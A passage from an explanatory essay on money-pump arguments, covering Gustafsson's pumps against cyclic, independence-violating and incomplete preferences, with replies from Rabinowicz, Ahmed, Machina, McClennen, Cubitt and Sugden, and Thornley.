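| Myopic | A⁻ | C |
| Naive | A, C or A⁻, depending on its plan | B or C |
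| Sophisticated | C | A⁻ |

So whether an agent with cyclic preferences loses anything depends on how it makes decisions as well as on what it prefers. An exploiter would have to know which kind of agent it was facing. This is not a problem for Gustafsson, who wants to show only that the preferences are irrational and thinks a rational agent with foresight uses backward induction.

The loss can be very large. Suppose the agent always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even when the preferred option costs a cent more, and however much the agent is already paying. The exploiter can then lengthen the tree to about a hundred million offers, each costing a cent more than the next. By the same reasoning as before, the agent pays $1,000,000.02 at the first offer. The pump also works for cycles of any length. The exploiter first asks for a small payment to leave the agent with A₁, then offers A₂,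 A₃ and so on up to Aₙ.

### Why it matters that the choice ends the tree

In the Upfront Money Pump, each choice that backward induction recommends ends the decision tree. The argument therefore needs to assume only that, as long as the agent has made no irrational choice, it remains rational and expects to be rational at any later point it can reach without making one.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue by contradiction. If it were rational to refuse both A⁻ and B, the agent would expect to take C at the end, so refusing B would mean giving up B for C, which is irrational. So if refusing A⁻ is rational, the agent will go on to take B. But then refusing A⁻ means giving up A⁻ for B, which is also irrational. Refusing A⁻ therefore cannot be rational.

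The proof still has a small gap, because it shows that refusing A⁻ is irrational but not that accepting it is rational. If the agent makes the mistake of refusing, it can't be sure of choosing well afterwards, and might even expect to end up keeping A by mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that the agent may well expect to take B if it refuses A⁻, in which case accepting A⁻ is clearly sensible. Gustafsson's book relies on the general principle that if refusing is irrational, accepting is rationally required.

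### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists the premises from which he concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational:

1. *Backward induction.* A rational agent uses it at every point that it can reach without an irrational choice.
2. *Unexploitability.* If walking away from every offer would give the agent X, it is irrational for it to knowingly follow a plan that gives it X⁻, a souring that it likes less.
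3. *Continuity along one dimension.* If X ≻ Y, then some souring of X falls between them, so that X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y.
4. *Decision-tree separability.* What is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.
5. *Possibility.* An agent with these preferences could face the tree.
6. *Preferential invulnerability.* If there is even one possible situation in which certain preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational everywhere.

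The continuity premise rules out an agent that prefers A to B but would pay nothing to get A instead of B. The premise may be too strong for an agent that cares only about things that come in whole units, such as coins. Gustafsson handles that case by replacing the certain payment with a small chance of having to pay.

Separability is more controversial. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent can remember its earlier choices and refuse any trade that would complete a pump. This is a form of resolute choice, which Gustafsson rejects and which matters most in the dispute over independence. *A confusion about preference orderings* points out the related assumption that an agent's past trades do not change how it ranks its current options.

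Under the invulnerability premise, the agent's chance of meeting an exploiter doesn't matter. That suits a theory of rationality, but anyone forecasting how advanced AI systems will behave also needs a reason to think that the systems will face decision trees like this one, or will fix their cyclic preferences as a precaution.

Some critics say the agent does nothing wrong in the Upfront Money Pump, because at the start it can't make its later self turn down B and C. A is therefore not really available, they argue, and A⁻ is the best the agent can get. Gustafsson agrees that taking A⁻ is reasonable given the agent's preferences. He blames the preferences, since they are the only reason the agent can't count on keeping A.

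The philosopher Brian Hedden compares an agent's successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where two people each choose sensibly but get a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. Nobody concludes that the players are irrational. Gustafsson replies that the players want different things, whereas the coffee drinker's successive selves have exactly the same preferences and know what the earlier ones chose, so they ought to be able to cooperate.

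Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic agents are exploitable but doubts that this makes them irrational. He compares them with someone who expects to be brainwashed into doubting a true claim. This person is right not to defer to their future opinion, yet a bookmaker can guarantee them a loss by offering some bets before the brainwashing and others after it. So a person can be exploitable and still have good grounds for their attitudes. The comparison is not exact, because the brainwashed person loses through a change of mind, while the coffee drinker's preferences never change. But it shows that the inference from exploitability to irrationality needs support. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question open in their joint paper.

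The fault could also lie in the sequence of choices. Thoma (2024) discusses Chrisoula Andreou's view that rationality constrains how choices fit together over time, so that an agent should not end up with a result in a worse category than one it could have had. This conflicts with the common view in decision theory that rationality constrains an agent only at a single moment.

### Self-regulation

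In 2017 the philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a policy, self-regulation, that would let a cyclic agent protect itself. A self-regulating agent works out which results it would accept if it could choose directly among all those in the decision tree. It then avoids, if it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not accept. It would never pick A⁻ from a list that also contained A, B and C, so in the Upfront Money Pump it refuses A⁻ and pays nothing.

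Gustafsson mainly replies that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent too. If refusing A⁻ is rational, the agent can foresee that it will get B, and it prefers A⁻ to B. Ahmed answers that the agent still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant because he is asking whether rationality requires acyclic preferences. But Ahmed's point bears directly on premise 1 of the coherence argument, since a self-regulating agent does not pursue a dominated strategy here.

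In his other reply, which bears directly on premise 1, Gustafsson constructs a tree in which self-regulation does not prevent the loss. The tree uses three equally likely events and three gambles. One minus sign means a small payment and two mean a slightly larger one, still small enough that C⁻⁻ ≻ A, A⁻⁻ ≻ B and B⁻⁻ ≻ C.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | A | B | C |
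| G⁻ | A⁻ | B⁻ | C⁻ |
| H | C⁻⁻ | A⁻⁻ | B⁻⁻ |

The agent starts with G and can pay at once to keep it, which gives it G⁻. If it refuses, it waits to see which event occurs, and the exploiter then offers to swap what it has won for the corresponding entry in H. The agent will accept in every case (if A comes up, for example, it prefers C⁻⁻), so refusing to pay at the start amounts to choosing H. But H offers the same three cups as G⁻, with the same probabilities, for a higher payment, so the agent prefers G⁻. Self-regulation does not help, because the agent would not have chosen either G⁻ or H over G, and it can't avoid both. It therefore takes G⁻, paying to keep a gamble it could have kept for free.

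A cyclic agent could instead compare the gambles event by event. In each event, it prefers what H gives to what G gives, so it might regard H as the better gamble and refuse G⁻. Gustafsson notes that the two ways of comparing gambles conflict, and counts this as another reason to think that the cycle is irrational. Taking H doesn't help the agent avoid exploitation, because H, considered as a lottery, is G with a payment added.

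### From cycles to transitivity

An agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste, and let A now be three lumps of sugar, B one and C two. Then A ≻ B, but B ~ C and C ~ A, because the drinker can't taste a difference of one lump. The Upfront Money Pump does not work on this drinker, who has no reason to swap A for C at the end.

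Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump covers only cycles of strict preference, and calls Gustafsson's extension of it the most interesting so far. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives two routes. The simpler one uses sourings to turn the drinker's preferences into a strict cycle:

1. By continuity, there is a souring of A such that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B.
2. Since C ~ A, a souring of A should be worse than C, so C ≻ A⁻.
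3. By continuity again, there is a souring of C such that C ≻ C⁻ ≻ A⁻.
4. Since B ~ C, a souring of C should be worse than B, so B ≻ C⁻.

The result is the cycle B ≻ C⁻ ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, which the exploiter can use the Upfront Money Pump on. But steps 2 and 4 assume a special case of transitivity that an agent might violate. For example, someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson acknowledges this and replies that such indifference behaves just like a preferential gap, so his pump against incomplete preferences would apply. The souring argument therefore depends on that pump.

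The second route uses gambles over three events, each with some chance of occurring:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | A | B | C |
| K | B | C | A |
| L | C | A | B |

This route assumes a dominance principle, under which one gamble is better than another if its result is at least as good in every event and better in some event that might occur. Whenever A ≻ B ≿ C ≿ A, the principle implies J ≻ K ≻ L ≻ J, a strict cycle. If the events are equally likely, J, K and L are the same lottery, and an agent that ranks lotteries cannot strictly prefer a lottery to itself. In that case the dominance principle rules out the original preferences even if no one tries to exploit the agent.

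Gustafsson also has a pump for the pattern A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A that needs neither of these assumptions. It adds an offer of C⁺, which is slightly better than C but still worse than B. The agent is offered A⁻, then B, then C⁺, and if it refuses all three, it chooses between A and C. At the third offer, it should take C⁺, since refusing might leave it with C and can't get it anything better than C⁺. Expecting this, it would take B at the second offer, and so A⁻ at the first. The reasoning requires an agent not to risk a worse result when it has no prospect of a better one. The pump also doesn't work on the drinker who cares only about taste, who is indifferent between B and C and so might prefer C⁺ to B.

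Transitivity can also fail when an agent has A ≿ B ≿ C but a preferential gap between A and C. These preferences contain no cycle, and neither route produces one. Gustafsson rules this case out by assuming completeness, which he defends with a separate money pump. He also uses completeness in the argument from C⁺, to infer that if A is not better than C⁺, then C⁺ is at least as good as A.

His arguments against cycles do not assume completeness. The Upfront Money Pump relies only on preferences in the cycle, so it makes no difference whether the agent can rank other pairs. He also doesn't need completeness when he extends the souring and gamble routes to strong acyclicity, the condition that if X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, then Xₙ is not better than X₁. Strong acyclicity and completeness together imply transitivity. If X ≿ Y ≿ Z, strong acyclicity implies that Z is not better than X, so an agent that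 can compare the two must have X ≿ Z.

If these arguments succeed, they therefore also apply to agents with preferential gaps. As far as its preferences have been described, the agent proposed for the shutdown problem already satisfies strong acyclicity, so it has no cycle to exploit.

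## Does avoiding loss over time require the independence axiom?

An agent can rank all lotteries without cycles or gaps and still violate independence. Whether such an agent has to lose anything depends mainly on whether it can stick to a plan.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people's preferences conflict with expected utility theory. *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out the prizes and their probabilities:

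| Lottery | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 89 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L₂ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₃ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L₄ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could be sure of a million dollars. They also prefer L₄ to L₃, because both will probably pay nothing and L₄ has the larger prize. No utility function fits both preferences. Within each pair the 89 per cent column is the same, so it cancels out. The first preference then requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

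Let A be $1 million for certain, and let B be a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. L₁ gives an 11 per cent chance of A, L₂ gives an 11 per cent chance of B, and both pay $1 million in the other 89 per cent of cases. L₃ and L₄ match L₁ and L₂ respectively, except that they pay nothing in the other 89 per cent of cases. Someone with Allais preferences prefers L₁ to L₂ but L₄ to L₃. These preferences violate what Gustafsson calls independence for constant outcomes, the principle that changing a part that two lotteries share never reverses the preference between them.

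The axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem differs slightly because it starts from a preference between A and B themselves. If the agent prefers A to B, the axiom requires L₃ ≻ L₄. If it prefers B to A, the axiom requires L₂ ≻ L₁. Allais preferences violate the axiom in either case. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, its preferences among these four lotteries do not violate the axiom, but it must still violate one of the theorem's four axioms, since no utility function fits its preferences.

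### The Independence Money Pump

Suppose the agent prefers A to B, and also L₄ to L₃. It starts with L₄ in the following form: if an event E occurs, which has a probability of 11 per cent, the agent gets B, and otherwise it gets nothing. An exploiter announces two offers in advance:

1. Before anyone knows whether E will occur, the agent can pay a small fee to keep L₄ and hear no more offers. This gives it L₄⁻.
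2. If the agent refuses and E occurs, it can swap B for A.

The exploiter sets the fee low enough that the agent still prefers L₄⁻ to L₃. An agent that uses backward induction reasons as follows:

1. If E occurred, it would swap B for A, because it prefers A.
2. Refusing to pay therefore gives it an 11 per cent chance of A and otherwise nothing, which is L₃.
3. It prefers L₄⁻ to L₃, so it pays.

If the agent had refused both offers, it would have kept L₄ for free. Since E determines the result either way, paying leaves the agent worse off by the fee whatever happens.

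A similar pump works on an agent that prefers B to A. This agent starts with $1 million for certain and can pay a fee to hear no more offers. If it doesn't pay and E occurs, the exploiter offers it B in exchange for the million. The agent knows that it would accept, so not paying amounts to choosing L₂. It prefers L₁, even after the fee, so it pays to keep a million dollars that it could have kept for free by declining the trade.

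Another of Gustafsson's pumps works however the agent compares A and B. The agent starts with a coin toss between L₂ and L₃, and can pay a fee at once to keep it. If it refuses, the exploiter waits for the coin to land and then offers to replace L₂ with L₁, or L₃ with L₄, for a slightly higher fee. The agent would accept either swap, so refusing at the start amounts to choosing a coin toss between L₁ and L₄ at the higher fee. Both coin tosses give a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. They differ only in the fee, so the agent pays the lower fee at the start.

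### The weak and strong versions

The Independence Money Pump supports only a weak version of independence: if X ≻ Y, then the agent does not prefer pY + (1−p)Z to pX + (1−p)Z. Gustafsson uses the same premises as in the Upfront Money Pump against cyclic preferences. They include decision-tree separability but not completeness or transitivity, so the argument, if it succeeds, also applies to agents with preferential gaps.

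The expected utility theorem needs the strong version, which says that if X ≻ Y, the mixture containing X is strictly better. The weak version is not enough. The traveller who cares only whether there is some chance of Cardiff satisfies it and the other three axioms, but no utility function fits that traveller's preferences. Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, argues that the versions of independence differ greatly in how far they support expected utility theory and in what it takes to defend them.

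To defend the strong version, he has to deal with two more kinds of agent that prefer A to B. One has a preferential gap between pA + (1−p)C and pB + (1−p)C, and he excludes it by assuming completeness. The other is indifferent between these mixtures, and he derives a violation of the weak version from its preferences:

1. Some souring of A falls between A and B, so A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B.
2. By a dominance principle, making one possible prize worse makes a lottery worse, so pA + (1−p)C ≻ pA⁻ + (1−p)C.
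3. The agent is indifferent between pB + (1−p)C and pA + (1−p)C, so by transitivity pB + (1−p)C ≻ pA⁻ + (1−p)C.
4. But A⁻ ≻ B, so the agent violates the weak version, and the exploiter can use the Independence Money Pump.

Suppose, for example, that the traveller also prefers to pay less on average when two lotteries both offer some chance of Cardiff. The traveller has a coin toss that leads to Amsterdam on heads and Cardiff on tails, and can pay $1 to keep it and hear no more offers. If the traveller refuses to pay and the coin lands heads, the exploiter will offer Cardiff for $10, and the traveller will accept. A traveller who refuses will then go to Cardiff however the coin lands, at an average cost of $5. Paying $1 is cheaper and still gives some chance of Cardiff, so the traveller pays.

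Since this argument assumes completeness, the case for the strong version can be no better than the case against preferential gaps.

### Green's and Hammond's theorems

Economists used to say that anyone who violated independence could be led to "make book against himself", although apparently nobody had published the argument. Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, worked out when this is true. He assumes that the agent has a continuous numerical measure of how good each lottery over money is, and therefore that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. An outsider who knows these preferences can let a lottery play out in stages and offer swaps along the way.

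Green proved that if the agent satisfies independence, it will never accept a series of swaps that leaves it with a lottery dominated by the one it started with. If the agent violates independence and the outsider can see how its initial gamble turns out, then for at least one initial gamble, the outsider can sometimes take money from the agent and never has to pay it any. For instance, an agent that prefers A to B and starts with L₃ will pay a fee to swap L₃ for L₄. If E then occurs, the agent will swap B for A, and it ends up with L₃ minus the fee.

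But Green's agent accepts any offer that improves on what it currently has, without considering what it will do later. An agent with foresight would see that it would later turn L₄ back into L₃, and would refuse to pay. Gustafsson's pump works even on an agent with foresight, by starting it with L₄ and charging it for protection from its own later choice.

Green also found that an agent whose initial wealth is certain does not need to satisfy independence. It is enough for its preferences to be quasi-convex, meaning that it never ranks a random mixture of two lotteries above both of them. Suppose an agent violates this condition by valuing two lotteries at $95 each and a coin toss between them at $100. It will pay $100 for the coin toss and then sell whichever lottery it wins for $95. Some theories that allow Allais preferences satisfy quasi-convexity, and Green concluded that his results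 strongly supported that condition but gave only qualified support to independence. However, quasi-convexity does not protect every agent with foresight. The agent that pays to keep its own million starts with certain wealth and can have quasi-convex preferences, but it still loses because it foresees a swap that it does not want its later self to make.

The economist Peter Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, derived independence without an exploiter. He considered rules that say which options are acceptable at each choice point of every finite decision tree, and that always allow at least one. He imposed two main conditions:

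- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same results achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same results in both.
- Consistency: what is acceptable at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree that still lies ahead. This is essentially decision-tree separability.

Two decision trees show the reasoning. Suppose the rule selects A when the only options are A and B. In the first tree, the agent has a chance p of reaching a choice between A and B, and otherwise gets C. By consistency it chooses A if it gets there, so its overall lottery is pA + (1−p)C. In the second tree, the agent chooses at the start between pA + (1−p)C and pB + (1−p)C. The same lotteries are achievable in both trees, so by consequentialism the agent must choose pA + (1−p)C in the second tree too, which is what independence requires. Adding a continuity condition gives expected utility theory.

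Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, recasts the result in terms of avoiding consequences the agent could have foreseen regretting. He concludes that preferences must be complete and transitive and must satisfy independence. But completeness follows directly from his definitions. He counts X as at least as good as Y if X is not regrettable in a choice between the two, and he requires every choice to include at least one option that is not regrettable. An agent that has a preferential gap and would accept either option therefore counts as indifferent.

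These theorems do not establish premise 1 of the coherence argument, because their conditions concern how choices in different decision trees fit together, not whether the agent loses anything. Hammond began his 1988 paper with the idea that acts are valued by their consequences, which he called "almost unquestioned". According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, Hammond thought the implications of this idea could resolve much of the controversy over the axioms. However, an agent with Allais preferences can accept the idea. If it always works out which achievable lottery it likes best and then carries out the plan that leads there, it satisfies the consequentialism condition and violates only consistency.

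### When the probabilities are unknown

Daniel Ellsberg found a similar pattern in 1961 for choices without known probabilities. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on either colour from the known urn than on either colour from the unknown one. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains this, because it would have to be below one half to make red the worse bet and above one half to make black the worse bet.

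Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that agents with such preferences are exploitable. Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and will tell the agent whether the colours match. If they match, a bet on red from the known urn pays exactly when a bet on red from the unknown urn does, so the agent will be indifferent between them. If they don't match, there are two possibilities:

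- The agent will like red from the unknown urn at least as much as red from the known urn. It then prefers the known urn now, but will be willing to swap whatever it hears.
- The agent will prefer red from the known urn. Since the colours differ, this bet now pays exactly when black from the unknown urn does, and red from the unknown urn pays exactly when black from the known urn does. The agent will therefore prefer black from the unknown urn to black from the known urn, and its preference about the black bets will reverse instead.

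Elga and Gustafsson then argue that an agent that can foresee such a reversal is open to a money pump. Earlier arguments relied on agents without foresight or on stronger assumptions about backward induction. Elga and Gustafsson assume that preferences are complete and transitive, and that once the agent learns something, it ignores what its bets would have paid in the cases now ruled out. They consider this last assumption undemanding, and many theories that permit Ellsberg's pattern include it. But defenders of Allais preferences reject a similar assumption about risk.

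### Risks already run

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that it is a mistake to assume separability for an agent that violates independence. His example is a mother with one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. After the toss, the loser points out that she still prefers a toss and asks her to toss again. If she considered only what lay ahead, she would have to agree, and would never stop tossing. Her sensible answer is that the child has already had a chance.

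Machina argued that an agent whose preferences are not separable across events has no reason to treat a risk as irrelevant just because it has passed. In the Independence Money Pump, an agent that reaches E has already run an 89 per cent risk of getting nothing. It can regard keeping B as completing L₄, and taking A as completing L₃. It preferred L₄ at the start, so it keeps B.

In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a related approach that he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out even when it would choose differently if deciding afresh. In the Independence Money Pump, a resolute agent that prefers A to B compares three plans. It can pay the fee, which gives it L₄⁻; refuse the fee and take A if E occurs, which gives it L₃; or refuse both offers, which gives it L₄. It likes L₄ best, so it refuses to pay and keeps B if E occurs. The table compares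 this agent with a myopic one and a sophisticated one.

| Way of choosing | Offer of the fee | Offer of A if E occurs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Refuses | Accepts | L₃ |
| Sophisticated | Pays | Not reached | L₄⁻ |
| Resolute | Refuses | Refuses | L₄ |

The resolute agent gets the lottery it wanted at the start and loses nothing. More generally, in any finite decision tree, an agent never follows a dominated plan if it ranks all its available plans, always ranks a dominated plan below the plan that dominates it, and carries out the plan it ranks highest. This is true even if its ranking violates independence. Premise 1 is therefore false for independence unless its defenders can exclude resolute agents.

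### Gustafsson's case against resoluteness

Gustafsson replies that resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone explains how it works. On one account, the agent sticks to its plan although it would prefer to abandon it, so if E occurs, it keeps B while preferring A. Gustafsson calls this irrational, because the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about. A defender can say that the plan gives the agent a better lottery than it could have expected without one. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but not to follow it later, when the agent could simply have a million dollars.

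On Machina's view, this objection assumes the separability that Gustafsson is trying to defend. The agent does prefer A to B when it faces only that choice, but the dispute is about whether it still does after running an 89 per cent risk of getting nothing. A simpler reply to premise 1 is that an agent can avoid a dominated strategy by acting irrationally.

On a second account, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it will want to keep B when the time comes. Gustafsson regards this as a concession, because if an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid exploitation, that suggests something was wrong with the original ones. He adds that adopting such a plan is an extra option that belongs in the decision tree, and that the exploiter could attach a cost to it. He makes the same point about an agent that binds itself to the plan so that it cannot deviate.

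The concession is limited, because the agent needs to change only what it will choose if E occurs. At the start it still prefers L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃, which violates expected utility theory. The point about an extra option applies to agents for which committing to a plan is a separate act. It is weaker against a program that works out a complete policy at the start and then runs it, because that program makes no separate commitment that someone could charge for.

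On the third account, outcomes include whether the agent kept to its plan. The agent distinguishes getting B by keeping to its plan from getting B otherwise, and prefers the former. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to care about keeping to a plan for its own sake, because an earlier decision gives no reason to act once the reasons for it have gone. He says the same about wanting not to be exploited, since a lost opportunity to keep something for free is a sunk cost. In a forum exchange about his money pump against preferential gaps, he wrote that a forgone option should not concern the agent later, and that his defence of separability, not the pump alone, rules out history-dependent policies.

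He acknowledges that this restricts what an agent may rationally want, which purely formal decision theory does not do. Without some restriction, the axioms would rule nothing out, because anyone could explain away a violation by describing the outcomes more finely. But his restriction is hard to accept in every case, since Machina's mother seems entitled to care whether her children had an equal chance.

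Whether a given person is a counterexample to the independence axiom can depend on what counts as an outcome, so describing outcomes more finely does not clearly favor critics of expected utility theory either. Someone who gets nothing from L₂ has given up a certain million, and may be much more upset than someone who gets nothing from L₄. If these count as different outcomes, a utility function can fit Allais preferences, and the agent no longer violates independence. Hammond's approach likewise requires consequences to include anything that ought to affect a decision, even regret or the decision process itself.

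### Avoiding pumps without consistent preferences

Resolute agents with Allais preferences still rank all lotteries in a single order. In *On money pumps* (2001), the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden show that an agent can avoid money pumps even without such a ranking. They formally define invulnerability to money pumps, add a requirement about taking opportunities for gain, called maximal opportunism, and prove that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

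The definition of invulnerability allows this because it concerns whether a series of trades can exploit the agent, whereas consistency assumptions such as transitivity and independence compare the agent's choices across different problems. An agent could start each finite decision tree by ruling out every plan that is certain to do worse than another, then choose arbitrarily among the rest and carry out its choice. It would never pay for something it could have kept for free or pass up a certain improvement. But it could trade A for B in one tree, B for C in another and C for A in a third, and its choices could also follow the Allais pattern.

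Cubitt and Sugden identify two further conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, imply that the agent's choices fit a single ordering and satisfy the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of independence. Invulnerability alone does not imply either.

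## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be exploited?

The money pumps against cycles and against violations of independence exploit strict preferences. An agent can have preferential gaps without having any of the preferences those pumps use, and if the gaps persist when one option is made slightly worse, no utility function can represent the agent's preferences. When applied to completeness, premise 1 of the coherence argument therefore depends on whether the gaps themselves lead to losses. Gustafsson presents a money pump meant to show that they do. Thornley replies that a simple policy protects the agent without making it act against any of its preferences.

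### Telling a gap from indifference

An agent with no strict preference between two options may pick either, whether it is indifferent or has a gap. Thornley tells the two cases apart by changing one option slightly. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, removing a bill from one pot is enough to make them prefer the other. But suppose they have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, even though they prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, they have a gap.

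No single utility function can represent such a gap. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of a pizza customer who prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom. Those two would then have equal utility, which contradicts the customer's preference for pepperoni.

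Some gaps might close as soon as either option gets any worse. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats these as indifference, because the distinction would make no practical difference. An expected utility maximizer with gaps wherever it is now indifferent would be no easier to exploit. Gustafsson therefore stipulates that a gap survives some worsening of at least one option.

The test can suggest that preferences are incomplete when they are not. A traveller who is indifferent between Austin and Boston, whether or not the Boston trip costs a dollar, would respond as if there were a gap, but their preferences may be complete and merely intransitive. The test therefore has to assume some rationality condition. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness.

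A single choice need not reveal a preference. Petersen (2023), in a discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, considers an agent that chooses among A, a slightly improved A⁺, and B, and has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. The agent may take B today and A⁺ tomorrow, so taking B does not show that it prefers B to A⁺.

A finite mind can't have ranked every possible pair of options, but Gustafsson argues that completeness doesn't require this. The mind only needs a procedure that would rank any two options if it compared them. Similarly, a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum.

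### Many utility functions instead of one

Robert Aumann, who studied utility without completeness in 1962, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal (quoted in Duarte 2026, *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*).

Aumann showed that an agent with gaps in its preferences can still have a utility function that respects all the preferences it does have. If X ≻ Y, the function gives X the higher expected utility, and if X ~ Y, it gives them the same. But it also ranks pairs that the agent does not rank, so the function alone does not show where the gaps are.

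In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok represented the gaps as well, by using a set of utility functions:

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every utility function in the set.

If the functions disagree, the agent has a gap. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, preferences have a representation of this form if and only if they satisfy four conditions:

- Every lottery is at least as good as itself.
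- Preferences are transitive.
- If X ≽ Y, then mixing the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion, preserves the preference.
- Preferences survive limits. If X₁ ≽ Y₁, X₂ ≽ Y₂ and so on, and the two sequences approach X and Y, then X ≽ Y.

The proof resembles the geometric proof of the Dutch book theorem. Because of the mixing condition, whether X ≽ Y depends only on how the probabilities in X differ from those in Y. The differences that the agent finds acceptable form a closed convex cone, and any such cone is an intersection of half-spaces, each corresponding to one utility function. If a single function is enough, the preferences are complete and the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

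Suppose the set contains two functions. Both give the egg 100 and each dollar 1, but one gives the album 50 and the other gives it 150. The egg is worth more than the album under the first function and less under the second, and this stays true if the egg comes with an extra dollar or costs a dollar. The gap does have a limit, because an egg with $51 is worth 151, which is more than the album under either function.

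Duarte extends this kind of representation to choices whose consequences are quantum measurements, and points out that an incomplete ranking can satisfy a condition that some of the individual functions violate, because the ranking contains only what all the functions agree on.

Gaps also make it harder to say when one gamble is worse than another. Suppose a coin toss has determined which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone has added a dollar to the left box. Every utility function in the set gives the left box a higher expected utility, by exactly 1, so for an agent that ranks lotteries, the right box is a souring of the left one. But if the agent could see inside, it would have a gap between the boxes however the coin had landed, since a dollar is not enough to settle the comparison. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson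 (2025) argue that rationality requires preferring the left box. Their argument uses transitivity, the sure-thing principle, and the claim that reasoning from the chances is appropriate at least where every outcome is comparable. If they are right, taking the right box is a mistake, even though the agent is certain not to get anything it likes less than what the left box holds.

### A money pump that permits a loss

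Let A be the egg, B the album and A⁻ the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A⁻ and has a gap between B and each of them. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, it starts with A and has up to two choices:

1. Keep A, or swap it for B and continue.
2. Keep B, or swap it for A⁻.

The agent does not prefer A to B, so it may swap A for B. It does not prefer B to A⁻, so it may then swap B for A⁻. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with A⁻ when it could have kept A.

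But the agent doesn't have to make both trades. It can keep A or stop at B without going against its preferences. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing only if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, so this one isn't forcing. The exploiter also risks swapping the album for the egg without being paid.

An agent with incomplete preferences does differ from an expected utility maximizer in this pump. A maximizer that is indifferent between A and B prefers B to A⁻, so it refuses the second swap. A maximizer with foresight can break ties however it likes and still never end up with less than the best it could have had. An agent with incomplete preferences needs a further rule to be sure of avoiding a loss.

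### Why Gustafsson thinks the first swap is irrational

Gustafsson's rule is for the agent to keep A. He argues that the first swap is irrational, whatever the agent goes on to do:

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because it leads to A⁻ when the agent could have had A.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
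3. The second swap can't be the irrational one. Once the agent holds B, the only question is whether to have B or A⁻, and it prefers neither.
4. So if the agent makes both swaps, the first is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even if the agent then stops at B.

He calls the resulting requirement Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. If an agent can either take X now or go on to choose between X⁻ and some Y that it does not prefer to X⁻, it must take X.

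He adds that an agent left with A⁻ would have reason to regret only the first swap, because in the second it gave up something it did not prefer to what it got.

Rabinowicz challenges step 2. He supposes that the agent is undecided between two complete orderings, B ≻ A ≻ A⁻ and A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. The first swap improves things on one ordering and the second improves things on the other, so neither seems irrational. But together the two swaps make things worse on both orderings. Gustafsson objects that an agent that reasons like this ignores what it will do next. Rabinowicz suggests an amended case in which the agent wrongly expects to stop at B. Gustafsson replies that if no single choice is irrational, the irrationality of the whole sequence never guides the agent away from completing it.

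The reply explains why step 2 appeals to someone seeking advice at a particular moment. The reply is weaker for an agent that chooses a whole plan in advance, because such an agent has a reason not to plan an irrational sequence.

### The Precaution Money Pump

An agent that follows Gustafsson's requirement can't be exploited in the Single-Souring Money Pump. But in his next decision tree, the same requirement leads the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

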